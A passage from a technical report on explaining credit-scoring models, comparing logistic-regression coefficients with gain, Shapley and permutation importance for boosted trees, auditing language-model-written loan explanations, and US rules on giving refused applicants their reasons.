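*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, explains that gain in this example is the reduction in mean squared error. In the first model, the average score is 20 and the mean squared error around it is 1,200. Splitting on P separates out a group whose scores are all zero. The other group averages 40 and has a mean squared error of 1,600, but it contains only half the borrowers, so it contributes 800 to the overall error. P's gain is therefore 400, and splitting on Q then removes the remaining 800.

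The second model adds 10 points whenever Q is present. Its mean squared error before any split is 1,425. Splitting on Q first removes 625 of that, while splitting on P first would remove 400, so the algorithm starts with Q. Splitting on P then removes the remaining 800. Q's share of the importance has dropped from 67% to 44%, even though the only change to the model was to increase Q's effect on the output.

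The 80 points depend on both inputs together, and most of the credit for them goes to whichever input the tree splits on second. In the first model, P and Q are interchangeable, so the algorithm could equally have split on Q first. The predictions would have been identical, but Q's share would have been 33%. In the second model, splitting on P first would have given Q a share of 72%.

Split count fails in the same way. In each tree, the first input splits once and the second splits both resulting groups, so Q's count falls from two to one. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that neither gain nor split count is a reliable measure of global importance. Permutation importance and Shapley attribution, which the next section covers, both rank Q above P in the second model. A large ensemble will usually contain trees of both orders, which should reduce the effect, but the calculation itself does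 not remove it.

### Inputs with many possible split points

A tree can split a yes-or-no input, such as a past bankruptcy, in only one place. It can split utilisation in whole percentages in about a hundred places, and income in dollars can have thousands. An input with unordered categories, such as occupation, can have even more possible splits if the software considers every way of dividing the categories into two groups. Four categories give seven possible splits, and twenty give more than half a million.

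The algorithm keeps the best cut it finds for each input, so an input with more possible cuts has more chances to look predictive by luck, just as some useless inputs pass a significance test when a developer tries enough of them. Neighbouring cuts on one input divide the borrowers almost identically, which reduces the advantage of having more cuts but does not remove it.

The other source of the bias is that the algorithm chooses and scores each split using the same borrowers. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance*, prove that, leaving aside the penalties, gain on the training data is never negative. Even a random split almost always has a positive gain, because two random groups of borrowers rarely have exactly the same default rate. Splitting the 1,000 borrowers above by coin toss would give an average gain of about 0.5.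 That is tiny next to 31, but these errors never cancel out because no split can have a negative gain.

Small amounts add up in deep trees. A useless split earns about as much in a group of 50 borrowers as in a group of 1,000, and a deep tree has many more small groups. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, put a bound on the expected total importance of all useless inputs in a tree. It is proportional to

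*d* × log(*np*)/*m*

where *d* is the maximum depth, *n* the number of cases, *p* the number of inputs and *m* the smallest number of cases allowed in a leaf. Halving the minimum leaf size can thus roughly double the credit that goes to noise. In the extreme case, where no input has any relation to the outcome and the tree keeps splitting until every leaf holds one case, the useless inputs share credit for explaining all the variation in the outcome.

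This can badly distort a ranking, as Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) showed with simulations in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They gave random forests 120 cases and five inputs, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Over 1,000 runs in which no input was related to the outcome, Gini importance strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. They then made the two-category input a strong predictor, so that the outcome occurred in 30% of cases in one category and 70% in the other. Its average importance barely rose, and the scores still did not identify it as the predictive input. The bias also hurt predictions. The standard forest misclassified 40% of new cases, compared with 34% for a forest that chose its splits by statistical tests.

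A lender has far more than 120 borrowers, but the problem can persist in larger samples. Adler and Painsky tested boosted trees on 6,000 cases, with one continuous input and four with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. When all five were unrelated to the outcome, the two with the most categories together received almost 90% of the gain in LightGBM and in a standard implementation of boosting. When only the ten-category input was related to the outcome, with rates of 30% and 70% as before, it received only 42% of the gain in LightGBM and 37% in the standard version. In CatBoost, which converts categories into numbers more cautiously, it received 91% on that package's own similar score. They did not test XGBoost because it would have needed a separate yes-or-no input for each category and taken too long.

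Tree depth matters as much as the theory predicts. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, simulated 1,000 cases with ten inputs. Only one, a yes-or-no input, carried any information, and only a little, since the outcome occurred 55% of the time with it and 45% without. Its average importance rank was about fourth in forests of trees three levels deep, but it ranked last in all 100 repetitions when the trees were ten levels deep. Boosted trees are often only a few levels deep, as they were in Adler and Painsky's tests, so they avoid the most severe distortion. However, there are many more of them, and the later ones have mostly noise left to fit.

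The bias is milder when the inputs are of similar types. Zhou and Hooker found that the standard score and three corrected scores agreed on the two most important inputs in Boston house-price data, where nearly all the inputs are continuous. In census data with mixed input types, the standard score ranked a column of random numbers third of fourteen inputs for predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. Credit files usually mix types too, so ranking a lender's inputs by gain is likely to overstate the importance of income and balances and understate that of rare yes-or-no facts such as bankruptcy.

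### Scoring splits on cases the tree has not seen

The obvious remedy is to score each split on cases that the algorithm did not use to choose it. Random forests already have such cases, because the random sample for each tree typically leaves out about a third of them (the out-of-bag cases). For boosted trees, the developer can leave some borrowers out of training and score the splits on them.

Zhou and Hooker calculate the gain from both the training cases and the held-out cases. The usual impurity of a group is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of defaulters and repayers. They replace each squared share with the share among the group's training cases multiplied by the share among its held-out cases. Recalculating the usual gain on the held-out cases alone doesn't work, because it can't be negative there, just as it can't be on the training cases.

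Suppose a useless split divides training borrowers with a 10% default rate into two equal halves that happen to have rates of 12% and 8%. The usual impurity is 0.18 before the split and averages 0.1792 after it, so the split reduces impurity by 0.0008. Among held-out borrowers, the expected rate is 10% in both halves. The mixed impurity is 0.196 in one half and 0.164 in the other, which average 0.18, so the expected reduction is zero. In a particular sample the reduction may be slightly above or below zero, but over many splits these errors tend to cancel.

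In Zhou and Hooker's simulation with deep trees, this correction raised the informative input from last place to an average rank of 1.69. Li and colleagues used the out-of-bag cases differently, measuring how closely each input's contribution to a tree's predictions moves with the outcome. They simulated 1,000 cases with 50 inputs, five of them informative but with deliberately weak signals, and calculated the probability that a random informative input scores above a random useless one. With deep trees and a yes-or-no outcome, this probability was 0.12 for the standard score, far worse than chance. Recalculating impurity on the out-of-bag cases alone raised it only to 0.18, while Zhou and Hooker's score reached 0.72 and Li and colleagues' score reached 0.76.

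Another approach is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) introduces a corrected score that is almost as fast to compute as the standard one. In the same deep-tree test by Zhou and Hooker, the corrected score gave the informative input an average rank of 1.93.

It is less clear how well these methods suit boosted trees. Zhou and Hooker write that their method extends easily to any tree-based model. Zhang and colleagues disagree, because the method's proof relies on squared error and boosting packages often minimise other measures. Their own version, unbiased gain, starts from the kind of formula XGBoost uses. It multiplies totals from the training cases by averages from held-out cases, and draws the same number of held-out cases for the group being split and for each of the two resulting groups. A useless input then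 has an expected score of zero.

On 14 real datasets with more than 30 inputs each, Zhang and colleagues ranked the inputs by various scores, kept the top 10%, 20% or 30%, and refitted the model. Choosing inputs by unbiased gain led to better average accuracy than choosing them by ordinary gain, permutation importance or Shapley attribution. This is good evidence that unbiased gain helps developers choose inputs. The results can't show that it ranks the chosen inputs correctly, because nobody knows the inputs' true importance in real data.

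An input can have a corrected score near zero and still affect decisions. Suppose a model has fitted noise in the identity of each applicant's employer. The corrected gain for employer will be close to zero because those splits don't help with new borrowers, but the model still uses them, and the lender may refuse an applicant because of one. A compliance officer who wants to know which inputs can affect a decision should not treat a corrected score of zero as proof that the model ignores the input.

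Changing how the trees choose splits would correct the model as well as the importance score. Adler and Painsky choose which input to split on by cross-validation. They find the best cut on four fifths of the cases in a group, test it on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has been used for testing. In their simulation, the informative input's share of gain rose to 99.5%. They also tested the method on real data about whether employees should get access to company resources. One input, which identified the resource, had 7,518 different values. It ranked high in all three standard packages, but two of them predicted better without it. The cross-validated version gave it almost no importance.

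Changing how boosted trees choose splits need not make them less accurate. Zhang and colleagues built a boosting program that uses held-out cases to choose inputs and decide when to stop splitting. Across 60 datasets, its average rank for accuracy was 1.72 out of four, ahead of CatBoost (2.43), LightGBM (2.85) and XGBoost (3.00). Adler and Painsky's simpler program was about as accurate as the standard packages, a little better on some datasets and worse on others.

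Widely used software has been slow to adopt these ideas. In July 2026 the Python library scikit-learn still scored the inputs of random forests on the training splits. A note in its code warns that the results can mislead for inputs with many distinct values and recommends permutation importance instead. The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no corrected score, but they do list a fix to a boosting method that had scaled impurity wrongly and sometimes grown unexpected trees. A bank that refits an old model with the new version may therefore see its importance scores change because of the fix alone. The R package ranger already offers the correction by Nembrini and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues have published code for theirs. A bank that uses XGBoost or LightGBM should check how its version calculates gain before relying on the importance ranking.

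A validator can also run a simple test with any package by adding a shuffled copy of each input, refitting the model and comparing the scores. A shuffled copy has the same number of distinct values as the original but no relation to default. If occupation's gain is no higher than its shuffled copy's, that gain is probably noise.

### How correlated inputs divide gain

Each split uses only one input, so when two inputs carry much the same information, only one of them gets credit for that split. The lender described earlier has two measures of utilisation, U1 and U2, from two bureaus whose records almost always agree. If splitting on U1 would give a gain of 31.3 and splitting on U2 would give 31.2, the algorithm splits on U1 and credits it with the full 31.3. U2 gets no credit for that split and can add little further down the tree, because the split on U1 has already captured most of what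 U2 could contribute.

Suppose a model has a single measure of utilisation, and missed payments account for 44% of the gain, utilisation for 36% and file age for 20%. If the model instead has both bureaus' measures, U1 and U2, and U1 always gives slightly better splits, U1 gets nearly all of the 36% and U2 almost none. If neither is consistently better, each gets about 18%. Both then rank below file age, although utilisation as a whole contributes as much as before.

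The division of credit between U1 and U2 can also depend on a training setting. Chen and Guestrin describe column subsampling, which gives each tree only a random selection of the inputs to prevent overfitting. If each input has an even chance of being available, a quarter of the trees can use U1 but not U2, a quarter U2 but not U1, and a quarter both. Trees that can use both split on U1, so U1 receives about two thirds of utilisation's credit, or 24%. U2's share rises from almost nothing to 12%, although U2 is no more informative than before.

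Subsampling can also raise the importance of an input that adds no information of its own. If people with high utilisation tend to hold more store cards, a tree without access to utilisation will split on the number of store cards instead. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) identifies a preference for correlated inputs in how forests build their trees. This substitution is harmless for prediction, but a reader of the ranking might conclude that the model needs the number of store cards.

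The corrections for many-valued inputs don't solve this. Li and colleagues' bound assumes that useless inputs are unrelated to the informative ones, and in their test on genetic data they shuffled the useless inputs to ensure this. They list correlated inputs among the open questions.

Because gain is a sum, a reviewer can add up the scores of inputs that measure the same thing. U1 and U2, two bureaus' versions of one fact, together get about 36% however the trees divide it, just as the sum of their coefficients was stable in the logistic regression. This is harder with income, utilisation and missed payments, which overlap only partly, because someone has to decide which of them belong together.

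Without such grouping, a change in the ranking is poor evidence that a model has changed. If the second bureau's records become slightly cleaner next year, U1's importance could fall from 36% to almost zero when the lender refits the model, even though few applicants' predictions change.

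## How do coefficients and split-based importance compare as explanations?

Model documentation often presents both coefficients and gain scores as a list of inputs with a number beside each. The table compares what a reader can do with the two lists.

| | Logistic regression coefficients | Gain scores of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The sign shows whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk | None, because gain has no sign |
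| Unit | Log-odds per unit of the input | Share of the total improvement in fit |
| Statistical uncertainty | Fitting software reports a standard error | None reported, so the developer must refit the model on resampled data |
| Single decision | Coefficient × the applicant's difference from a reference applicant | No use, because every applicant gets the same scores |
| Rebuilding the prediction | Exact, once the reader has the constant | Impossible |
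| Correlated inputs | Credit can divide almost arbitrarily, even with opposite signs | Credit can divide almost arbitrarily, but never with opposite signs |

### A model and a summary of a model

The example model consists entirely of three coefficients and a constant, so anyone who has these and the refused applicant's file can calculate the 33%. Even without the constant, a reader could calculate that this applicant's odds of default are 6.9 times the average applicant's.

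The small tree in the previous section had gain shares of 54%, 43% and 4%, which aren't enough to work out any applicant's risk. Two models can have the same importance scores and make opposite predictions. If we swap the outcomes of the 1,000 borrowers used to fit that tree, so that the 100 defaulters repaid and the 900 repayers defaulted, every prediction error changes sign. The gain formula squares the sums of the errors, so the algorithm still makes the same splits with the same gains. But the new tree rates the old tree's riskiest borrowers as the safest. In a logistic regression fitted to the swapped records, every coefficient would change sign.

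Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) note in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that gain, cover and split count also don't show how predictions would change without an input or how inputs interact. Coefficients are only slightly better at showing the first. If the developer drops utilisation and refits the example model, the other coefficients will change, and the old ones don't show by how much.

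The exact counterpart to the coefficients in a boosted model is the full list of its splits and leaf values. The list is enough to reproduce every prediction, but with 10,000 trees no one can read it. Summarising the trees loses information, as would publishing only a ranking of a logistic regression's inputs.

### Shapley attribution

Shapley attribution, often called SHAP after a software package, applies to both logistic regression and boosted trees. It explains a single prediction by dividing the gap between one applicant's prediction and a reference value, usually the average prediction, among the inputs. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

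To calculate it, start with a group of reference applicants and their average prediction. Give all of them the refused applicant's number of missed payments and record how far the average moves. Then do the same with utilisation, and then with file age. By now everyone in the group has the refused applicant's file, so the average equals that applicant's prediction. The size of each step can depend on the order, so the method averages over every order:

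attribution of input *i* = average over all orderings of [*v*(earlier inputs and *i*) − *v*(earlier inputs)]

where *v* is the average prediction once the listed inputs have the applicant's values. Three inputs have six orderings. Seventeen have about 356 trillion, so software either samples them or takes shortcuts through the structure of the trees.

In a linear model the order makes no difference. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, go through the algebra for independent inputs. Giving the reference group the applicant's value of one input replaces coefficient × average with coefficient × value, and all the other terms cancel, which leaves

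attribution = coefficient × (value − average)

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the formula also holds for correlated inputs if the method varies each input independently of the others. For the refused applicant, the formula gives the following.

| | Coefficient | Refused applicant minus average | Attribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
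| Missed payments | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.63 |
| Card utilisation | 0.02 | +45 | +0.90 |
| Age of file | −0.05 | −8 | +0.40 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.93** |

The features' contributions sum to exactly the difference between the average applicant's log-odds of −2.63 and the refused applicant's −0.7. Utilisation contributes most, although missed payments have the largest coefficient. The equality holds only for log-odds. If the developer attributes the probability instead, the contributions depend on the order in which the features are considered, even in a logistic regression.

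Subtracting the average can change the sign of an input's contribution. File age contributes −0.2 to the refused applicant's score, but its attribution is +0.40 because the applicant's four-year history is shorter than the average of twelve years. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) uses coefficient × value as the reference explanation for a logistic regression and Shapley attribution for boosted trees. Unless the inputs have an average of zero, these explanations use different baselines, and someone comparing them could mistake that for a difference between the models.

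With trees, the attributions depend on the order in which features are added. In the small tree, an applicant with a missed payment and high utilisation has a 40% risk, and one with a clean record, low utilisation and an old file has a 5% risk. Suppose the second is the only reference applicant. Adding the missed payment first raises the prediction from 5% to 10%, and adding high utilisation then raises it to 40%. In the opposite order, high utilisation leaves the prediction at 5%, and the missed payment adds all 35 percentage points. Averaging over the two orders attributes 20 points to the missed payment and 15 to utilisation. Unlike gain, these attributions have a direction and a unit, and they add up to the difference between the two applicants' predictions.

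They still don't let a reader reconstruct the model. The 15 points apply only to this applicant and this reference, and a reader would have to run the trees again to predict the risk at 50% utilisation. In the logistic regression, dividing the attribution of 0.90 by the difference of 45 gives the coefficient, which applies to every applicant.

### Which Shapley attribution?

The steps so far have used the interventional version, which changes some inputs and keeps the others at their reference values, whether or not the combination makes sense. The conditional version averages only over people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already considered, so giving an applicant high utilisation also changes the values assumed for other inputs that tend to accompany it.

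The choice matters a lot when a model uses the two bureaus' measures of utilisation. With coefficients of 0.05 and −0.03, the interventional version attributes +2.25 to the first measure and −1.35 to the second. With coefficients of 0.01 and 0.01, it attributes +0.45 to each. The conditional version gives each measure about +0.45 in both cases, because one measure nearly determines the other. It would split the credit this way even if the model used only one of them. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in a linear model of mortality, where body mass index received credit although the model did not include it.

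They argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They prefer the interventional version for a bank explaining its own model, and they tested this with a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. That result is close to guaranteed, because setting an input to its average removes exactly its interventional attribution. In a second test, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40. So a bank that wants to learn about borrowers rather than its model has some reason to prefer the conditional version.

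Boosted trees have a third version. The original algorithm for trees needs no reference applicants. When it reaches a split on an input it has not yet considered, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, show that the results of this path-dependent version can depend on how a tree is drawn. They built two trees that compute exactly the same function of two inputs but split on them in opposite orders. For the 27% of cases with a prediction of 1, against an average of 1.74, their numbers give these attributions:

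| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on the second input first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on the first input first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The ranking reverses although no prediction differs. The two trees are also almost tied on the criteria that training uses to choose the first split, so a slightly different sample could produce either tree. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a similar pair in which one input's attribution is positive in one tree and negative in the other, so the direction can reverse too. These constructed examples don't show how often the problem arises in an ensemble of thousands of trees, but it is easy to avoid by using the interventional version. According to Filom and colleagues, that version was already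 the default in the standard software in 2023, with a recommended 100 to 1,000 reference cases. A validator should check which version the developer ran.

### Objections to Shapley attribution as a measure of influence

Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between versions as a catch-22. The conditional version requires a model of how all the inputs relate to one another, and its attributions depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose the lender adds an exact copy of utilisation, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and the conditional averages move in the same steps as in the small tree. The attribution to missed payments then rises from 20 points to 25, while utilisation and its copy get 5 points each, 10 in total instead of 15.

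The interventional version avoids this modelling but runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a utilisation that contradicts the balance and limit in the same file. The training data contain no such cases, but the explanation still uses the model's output for them. Kumar and colleagues cite a demonstration by Slack and others that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates when scoring real applicants but not when scoring the artificial ones.

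Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show how extreme the effect can be in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of inputs to Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars. The model explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. But for one house worth 8.8, with a predicted price of 6.0, the tax rate received an attribution of 448. Some of the artificial houses used to calculate that figure had predicted prices near −1,000. A random forest was affected much less, probably because it averages observed prices and so can't predict a price outside their range. This should worry a developer who adds many interaction terms to a logistic regression to keep it readable.

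A more basic objection is to dividing credit among inputs at all. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. When two inputs are 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1, and each gets half the credit even though one is a hundred times the other. An equal split is defensible because setting either input to zero makes the product zero, but it doesn't show how the prediction responds to a change in either input.

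A positive attribution also does not mean that increasing the input would raise the prediction. In another of their examples, the model is 2 − (*x* − 1)², and *x* has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 gets an attribution of +2, but the prediction is already at its maximum of 2, so changing *x* in either direction would lower it.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can give credit to an input that is irrelevant to a prediction while giving none to a relevant one. The small tree gives a simple example of an irrelevant input receiving credit. An applicant with a clean record, an old file and 80% utilisation has a 5% risk, which would be the same at any utilisation. The reference applicant has a missed payment, low utilisation and a 10% risk. Utilisation gets +15 points and the clean record −20, because half of the orderings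 that Shapley values average over pass through an imaginary person with both high utilisation and a missed payment.

These objections mostly disappear for a logistic regression without interactions, if the analyst attributes log-odds and varies the inputs independently. The attribution then just rearranges the formula. For boosted trees, it averages over many hypothetical comparisons, some of little interest. It still explains much better than gain why one applicant's prediction differs from another's, but two teams reporting "SHAP values" for the same model may have calculated different quantities.

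### Permutation importance

The other shared measure, permutation importance, describes the whole model. If shuffling utilisation values among later borrowers, without refitting the model, lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.74, utilisation's importance is 0.06. The analyst can calculate this on borrowers who were not in the training data, so an input whose splits fitted only noise should score about zero. This is a clear advantage over gain.

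For a linear regression with squared error, the result is proportional to the square of the standardised coefficient. The example model's standardised coefficients of 0.72, 0.60 and −0.40 would give importances in the ratio 0.52 to 0.36 to 0.16 if the analyst measured squared changes in the log-odds. Like gain, these importances don't show the direction of an effect.

Shuffling also creates records of people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old loan applicant with a thirty-year credit history. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. After shuffling, the analyst evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

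Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, tests how much this distorts the ranking. Each simulation had 2,000 cases and ten inputs, five of which had a true coefficient of 1. When all the inputs were independent, linear regression, random forests and neural networks ranked them in the same order. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the forests and networks ranked that pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression kept the correct order.

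The forests went wrong because shuffling moved cases into regions with no training data. If two inputs nearly always rise together, no training case combines a high value of one with a low value of the other. For a shuffled case with that combination, each tree predicts an average from a region that does have data, often far from the original case, and the resulting error counts as importance. A linear model extrapolates into the empty region in a straight line, which was correct in this simulation because the true relationship happened to be linear. But a linear model could still give misleading importance scores if its coefficients were unstable. With coefficients of 0.05 and −0.03 on the two bureaus' measures, shuffling the first would move the log-odds two and a half times as much as shuffling a single measure with a coefficient of 0.02.

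Hooker and colleagues recommend either drawing the replacement values from cases whose other inputs are similar, or removing the input's information and refitting the model, and ideally both. Either remedy requires at least one more model and changes the score to measure what an input adds to the others. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct values of such a score for the same simulation. With the correlation at 0.9, each of the two correlated inputs scores 0.033, while the other inputs with a coefficient of 1 score 0.176 and one with a coefficient of only 0.5 scores 0.044. Ordinary shuffling overrates correlated inputs in a flexible model, and the remedy can make both inputs in a correlated pair look dispensable, so a bank shouldn't use either score alone to decide which inputs to drop.

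### When the two models rank inputs differently

In the hepatitis data that Breiman analysed in 2001, the 7th and 11th inputs stood out in the logistic regression. A random forest fitted to the same patients gave the highest permutation importance to the 12th and 17th. Breiman reports that the forest also predicted better, misclassifying 12.3% of patients compared with 17.4% for the regression. The forest misclassified 14.3% when given only the 12th input or only the 17th, and did no better when given both. He concluded that either one supplied virtually all the predictive power, and more generally that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about the world.

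A difference remained when Breiman calculated permutation importance for the regression too, with neither the 12th nor the 17th input among its top three. But the regression fitted poorly, as its error rate showed, and the coefficients of a poorly fitting model are a bad guide to which inputs matter.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, August 2026) uses a far larger dataset of 32,581 public loan records. Its main model combines four boosted models with a neural network and reaches an AUC of 0.954, compared with 0.936 for a single XGBoost model and 0.866 for a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The regression's largest positive coefficients are for the loan's size relative to income, its interest rate, and a flag for a previous default. In the ensemble's average Shapley attributions, loan size relative to income still ranks first, but the interest rate ranks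 twelfth of seventeen inputs and the default flag sixteenth. The loan's grade, an internal rating from A to G, ranks second.

Pratama and Tseng explain that the grade already reflects the interest rate and credit history, so the ensemble can get that information from the grade, whereas a linear model has to recover it from the separate parts. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the regression also had the grade as an input. But it had to treat the grade as a single number, with the same change in log-odds from A to B as from D to E, while trees can put a large step wherever the data show one. The interest rate and default flag may have captured part of what this linear term missed. The lasso may also have divided the weight between grade and interest rate fairly arbitrarily.

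Part of the gap probably comes from comparing coefficients with average attributions, which, like standardised coefficients, are small for rare events. The earlier bankruptcy input, with a coefficient of 2.0 and 1% of borrowers bankrupt, would have an average absolute attribution of 0.04, while utilisation, with a coefficient of 0.02, would average about 0.5. The same logistic regression would rank bankruptcy first by coefficient and last by average attribution. To separate the effect of the model from that of the measure, a validator should calculate average attributions for both models, using the same reference applicants and scale.

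Both rankings can still describe their own models accurately. In the regression, a previous default adds substantially to a borrower's log-odds, while in the ensemble, changing the previous-default flag has very little effect if the grade stays the same. Neither ranking establishes how much a previous default matters to repayment, because a borrower's history may have helped determine the grade.

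Importance rankings carry over between models for some purposes, such as choosing inputs. Schwartz and colleagues ranked the inputs of an XGBoost model on LendingClub data by Shapley attribution and kept the top ten, discarding the other 88.5%. Readable models built on those ten performed about as well as the full XGBoost model, though other sets of ten might have worked equally well.

Two explanation methods can rank the same model's inputs differently. Pratama and Tseng also explained their ensemble with LIME, which fits a small linear model around each case. LIME's top ten shared eight inputs with the Shapley list, but in a different order. Outright home ownership ranked first by LIME and eleventh by Shapley attribution.

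They also report that the sign of income's attribution is close to a coin flip, with the more common sign appearing in only 53% of the cases they explained. This is weaker evidence of instability than it sounds. In a plain logistic regression, income's attribution has one sign for applicants with below-average income and the opposite sign for those above the average, so even a perfectly stable coefficient would produce a figure near 50% if about half the applicants were on each side.

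### Explanations written by a language model

Few loan officers want to read a list of signed decimals, so some developers have a language model turn the attributions into a paragraph. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt contained the predicted risk, the applicant's details, the four strongest attributions with their signs, and the inputs that mattered most overall. It also included an instruction to describe how the named factors changed the risk.

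They then audited one case, an applicant with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The ensemble's predicted risk was 94%. Loan size had by far the largest attribution, +0.33, but the generated paragraph omitted it. The paragraph instead explained the risk by the applicant's age, income and venture purpose, which all had negative attributions. Age was not among the four factors in the prompt. The text was fluent and gave the correct overall risk level, so a busy reviewer could easily have accepted it.

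Pratama and Tseng say that one case can't establish how often this happens, and Phi-2 is far weaker than the language models available in late 2026. But the checks they propose are useful with any model. Software can test whether each factor in the text was among those supplied, whether its stated direction matches the sign of its attribution, and whether the text mentions the factor with the largest attribution. If a paragraph fails, the system can use a fixed template instead. Passing shows only that the paragraph matches the attributions, so any error in how the developer calculated them will also affect the text.

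## Which model can give a refused applicant the real reasons?

Logistic regression and boosted trees can both supply the reasons that US law requires. With either model, the lender first has to decide whom to compare the refused applicant with, and this choice can change which reason tops the list. Calculating the reasons then takes one multiplication per input for a logistic regression, but many runs of the model for boosted trees. With boosted trees, the lender also needs evidence that its explanation software works.

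### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve System's Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the Senate report on the 1976 amendments to the Act. The senators expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate, and that applicants would learn where their credit was weak.

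In 1982 the Federal Reserve, which then wrote Regulation B, issued an interpretation on how to select reasons from a credit score. The CFPB took over the regulation in 2011, and its current commentary still includes the approach. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. Lenders may use other methods if the results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

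The rule does not require a specific number of reasons, although the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must include every principal factor.

Sometimes the real reason lies outside the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, it must give the bankruptcy as the reason, whatever the score would have been. If an applicant has a passing score but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. The lender also can't just copy the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose those factors, but doing so does not satisfy the separate duty to explain the refusal.

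Two CFPB circulars used to explain how the duty applied to newer models. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them against ticking the nearest item on a sample form when that was not the actual reason. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

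Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and the appendix with its sample forms tells them to add or substitute reasons where the printed ones do not fit. Withdrawing the 2022 circular removed little technical help. According to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), an overview from the research non-profit FinRegLab, the circular stressed the need to validate explanation tools but did not discuss particular techniques, ways of validating them or accuracy thresholds.

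### One formula, several leading reasons

The refused applicant in the example has one missed payment, 80% utilisation and a four-year file. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 11%. Suppose also that applicants who barely pass average 0.1 missed payments, 60% utilisation and an eight-year file. Their average log-odds are −2.11, which corresponds to a risk of 10.8%. The best possible file might have no missed payments, no card balance and thirty years of history. Multiplying each coefficient by the difference between the refused applicant's value and the reference value gives the following contributions to the log-odds.

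| | Against the average applicant | Against applicants who barely pass | Against the best possible file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.63 | **0.81** | 0.90 |
| Card utilisation | **0.90** | 0.40 | **1.60** |
| Age of file | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| **Total** | 1.93 | 1.41 | 3.80 |

Utilisation is the main reason for refusal when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, as in the previous section, but missed payments are the main reason when the comparison is with people who barely pass. People who barely pass also use their cards heavily, so the applicant's 80% utilisation is less unusual among them, but few of them have missed a payment. The formula and the applicant's file are the same in every column, so even a linear model cannot rank the reasons until someone chooses the reference group.

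With three inputs, the notice could list all of them and the order would hardly matter. A real scorecard may have a dozen or more inputs and the notice may have room for only four reasons, so the reference group can determine whether a factor appears on the notice at all.

Regulation B accepts the first two comparisons. Because these can disagree about the leading reason, it is hard to say how similar another method's results must be. It is unclear whether comparison with the best possible file qualifies. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe using values at or near the most favourable ones as common practice, though they think a percentile such as the median is arguably more reasonable. In the table, comparing applicants with the best possible file moves missed payments from first or second place to last.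 It favours inputs with a long range, such as file age, because nearly everyone falls far short of thirty years.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains logistic regression by multiplying each coefficient by the input's value, without an explicit reference group. If the inputs are in their ordinary units, this in effect compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payments, no card balance and a credit file opened today. The refused applicant's four-year history then counts in their favour, and file age could never be a reason for refusing anyone. Neither method in the commentary would give that result.

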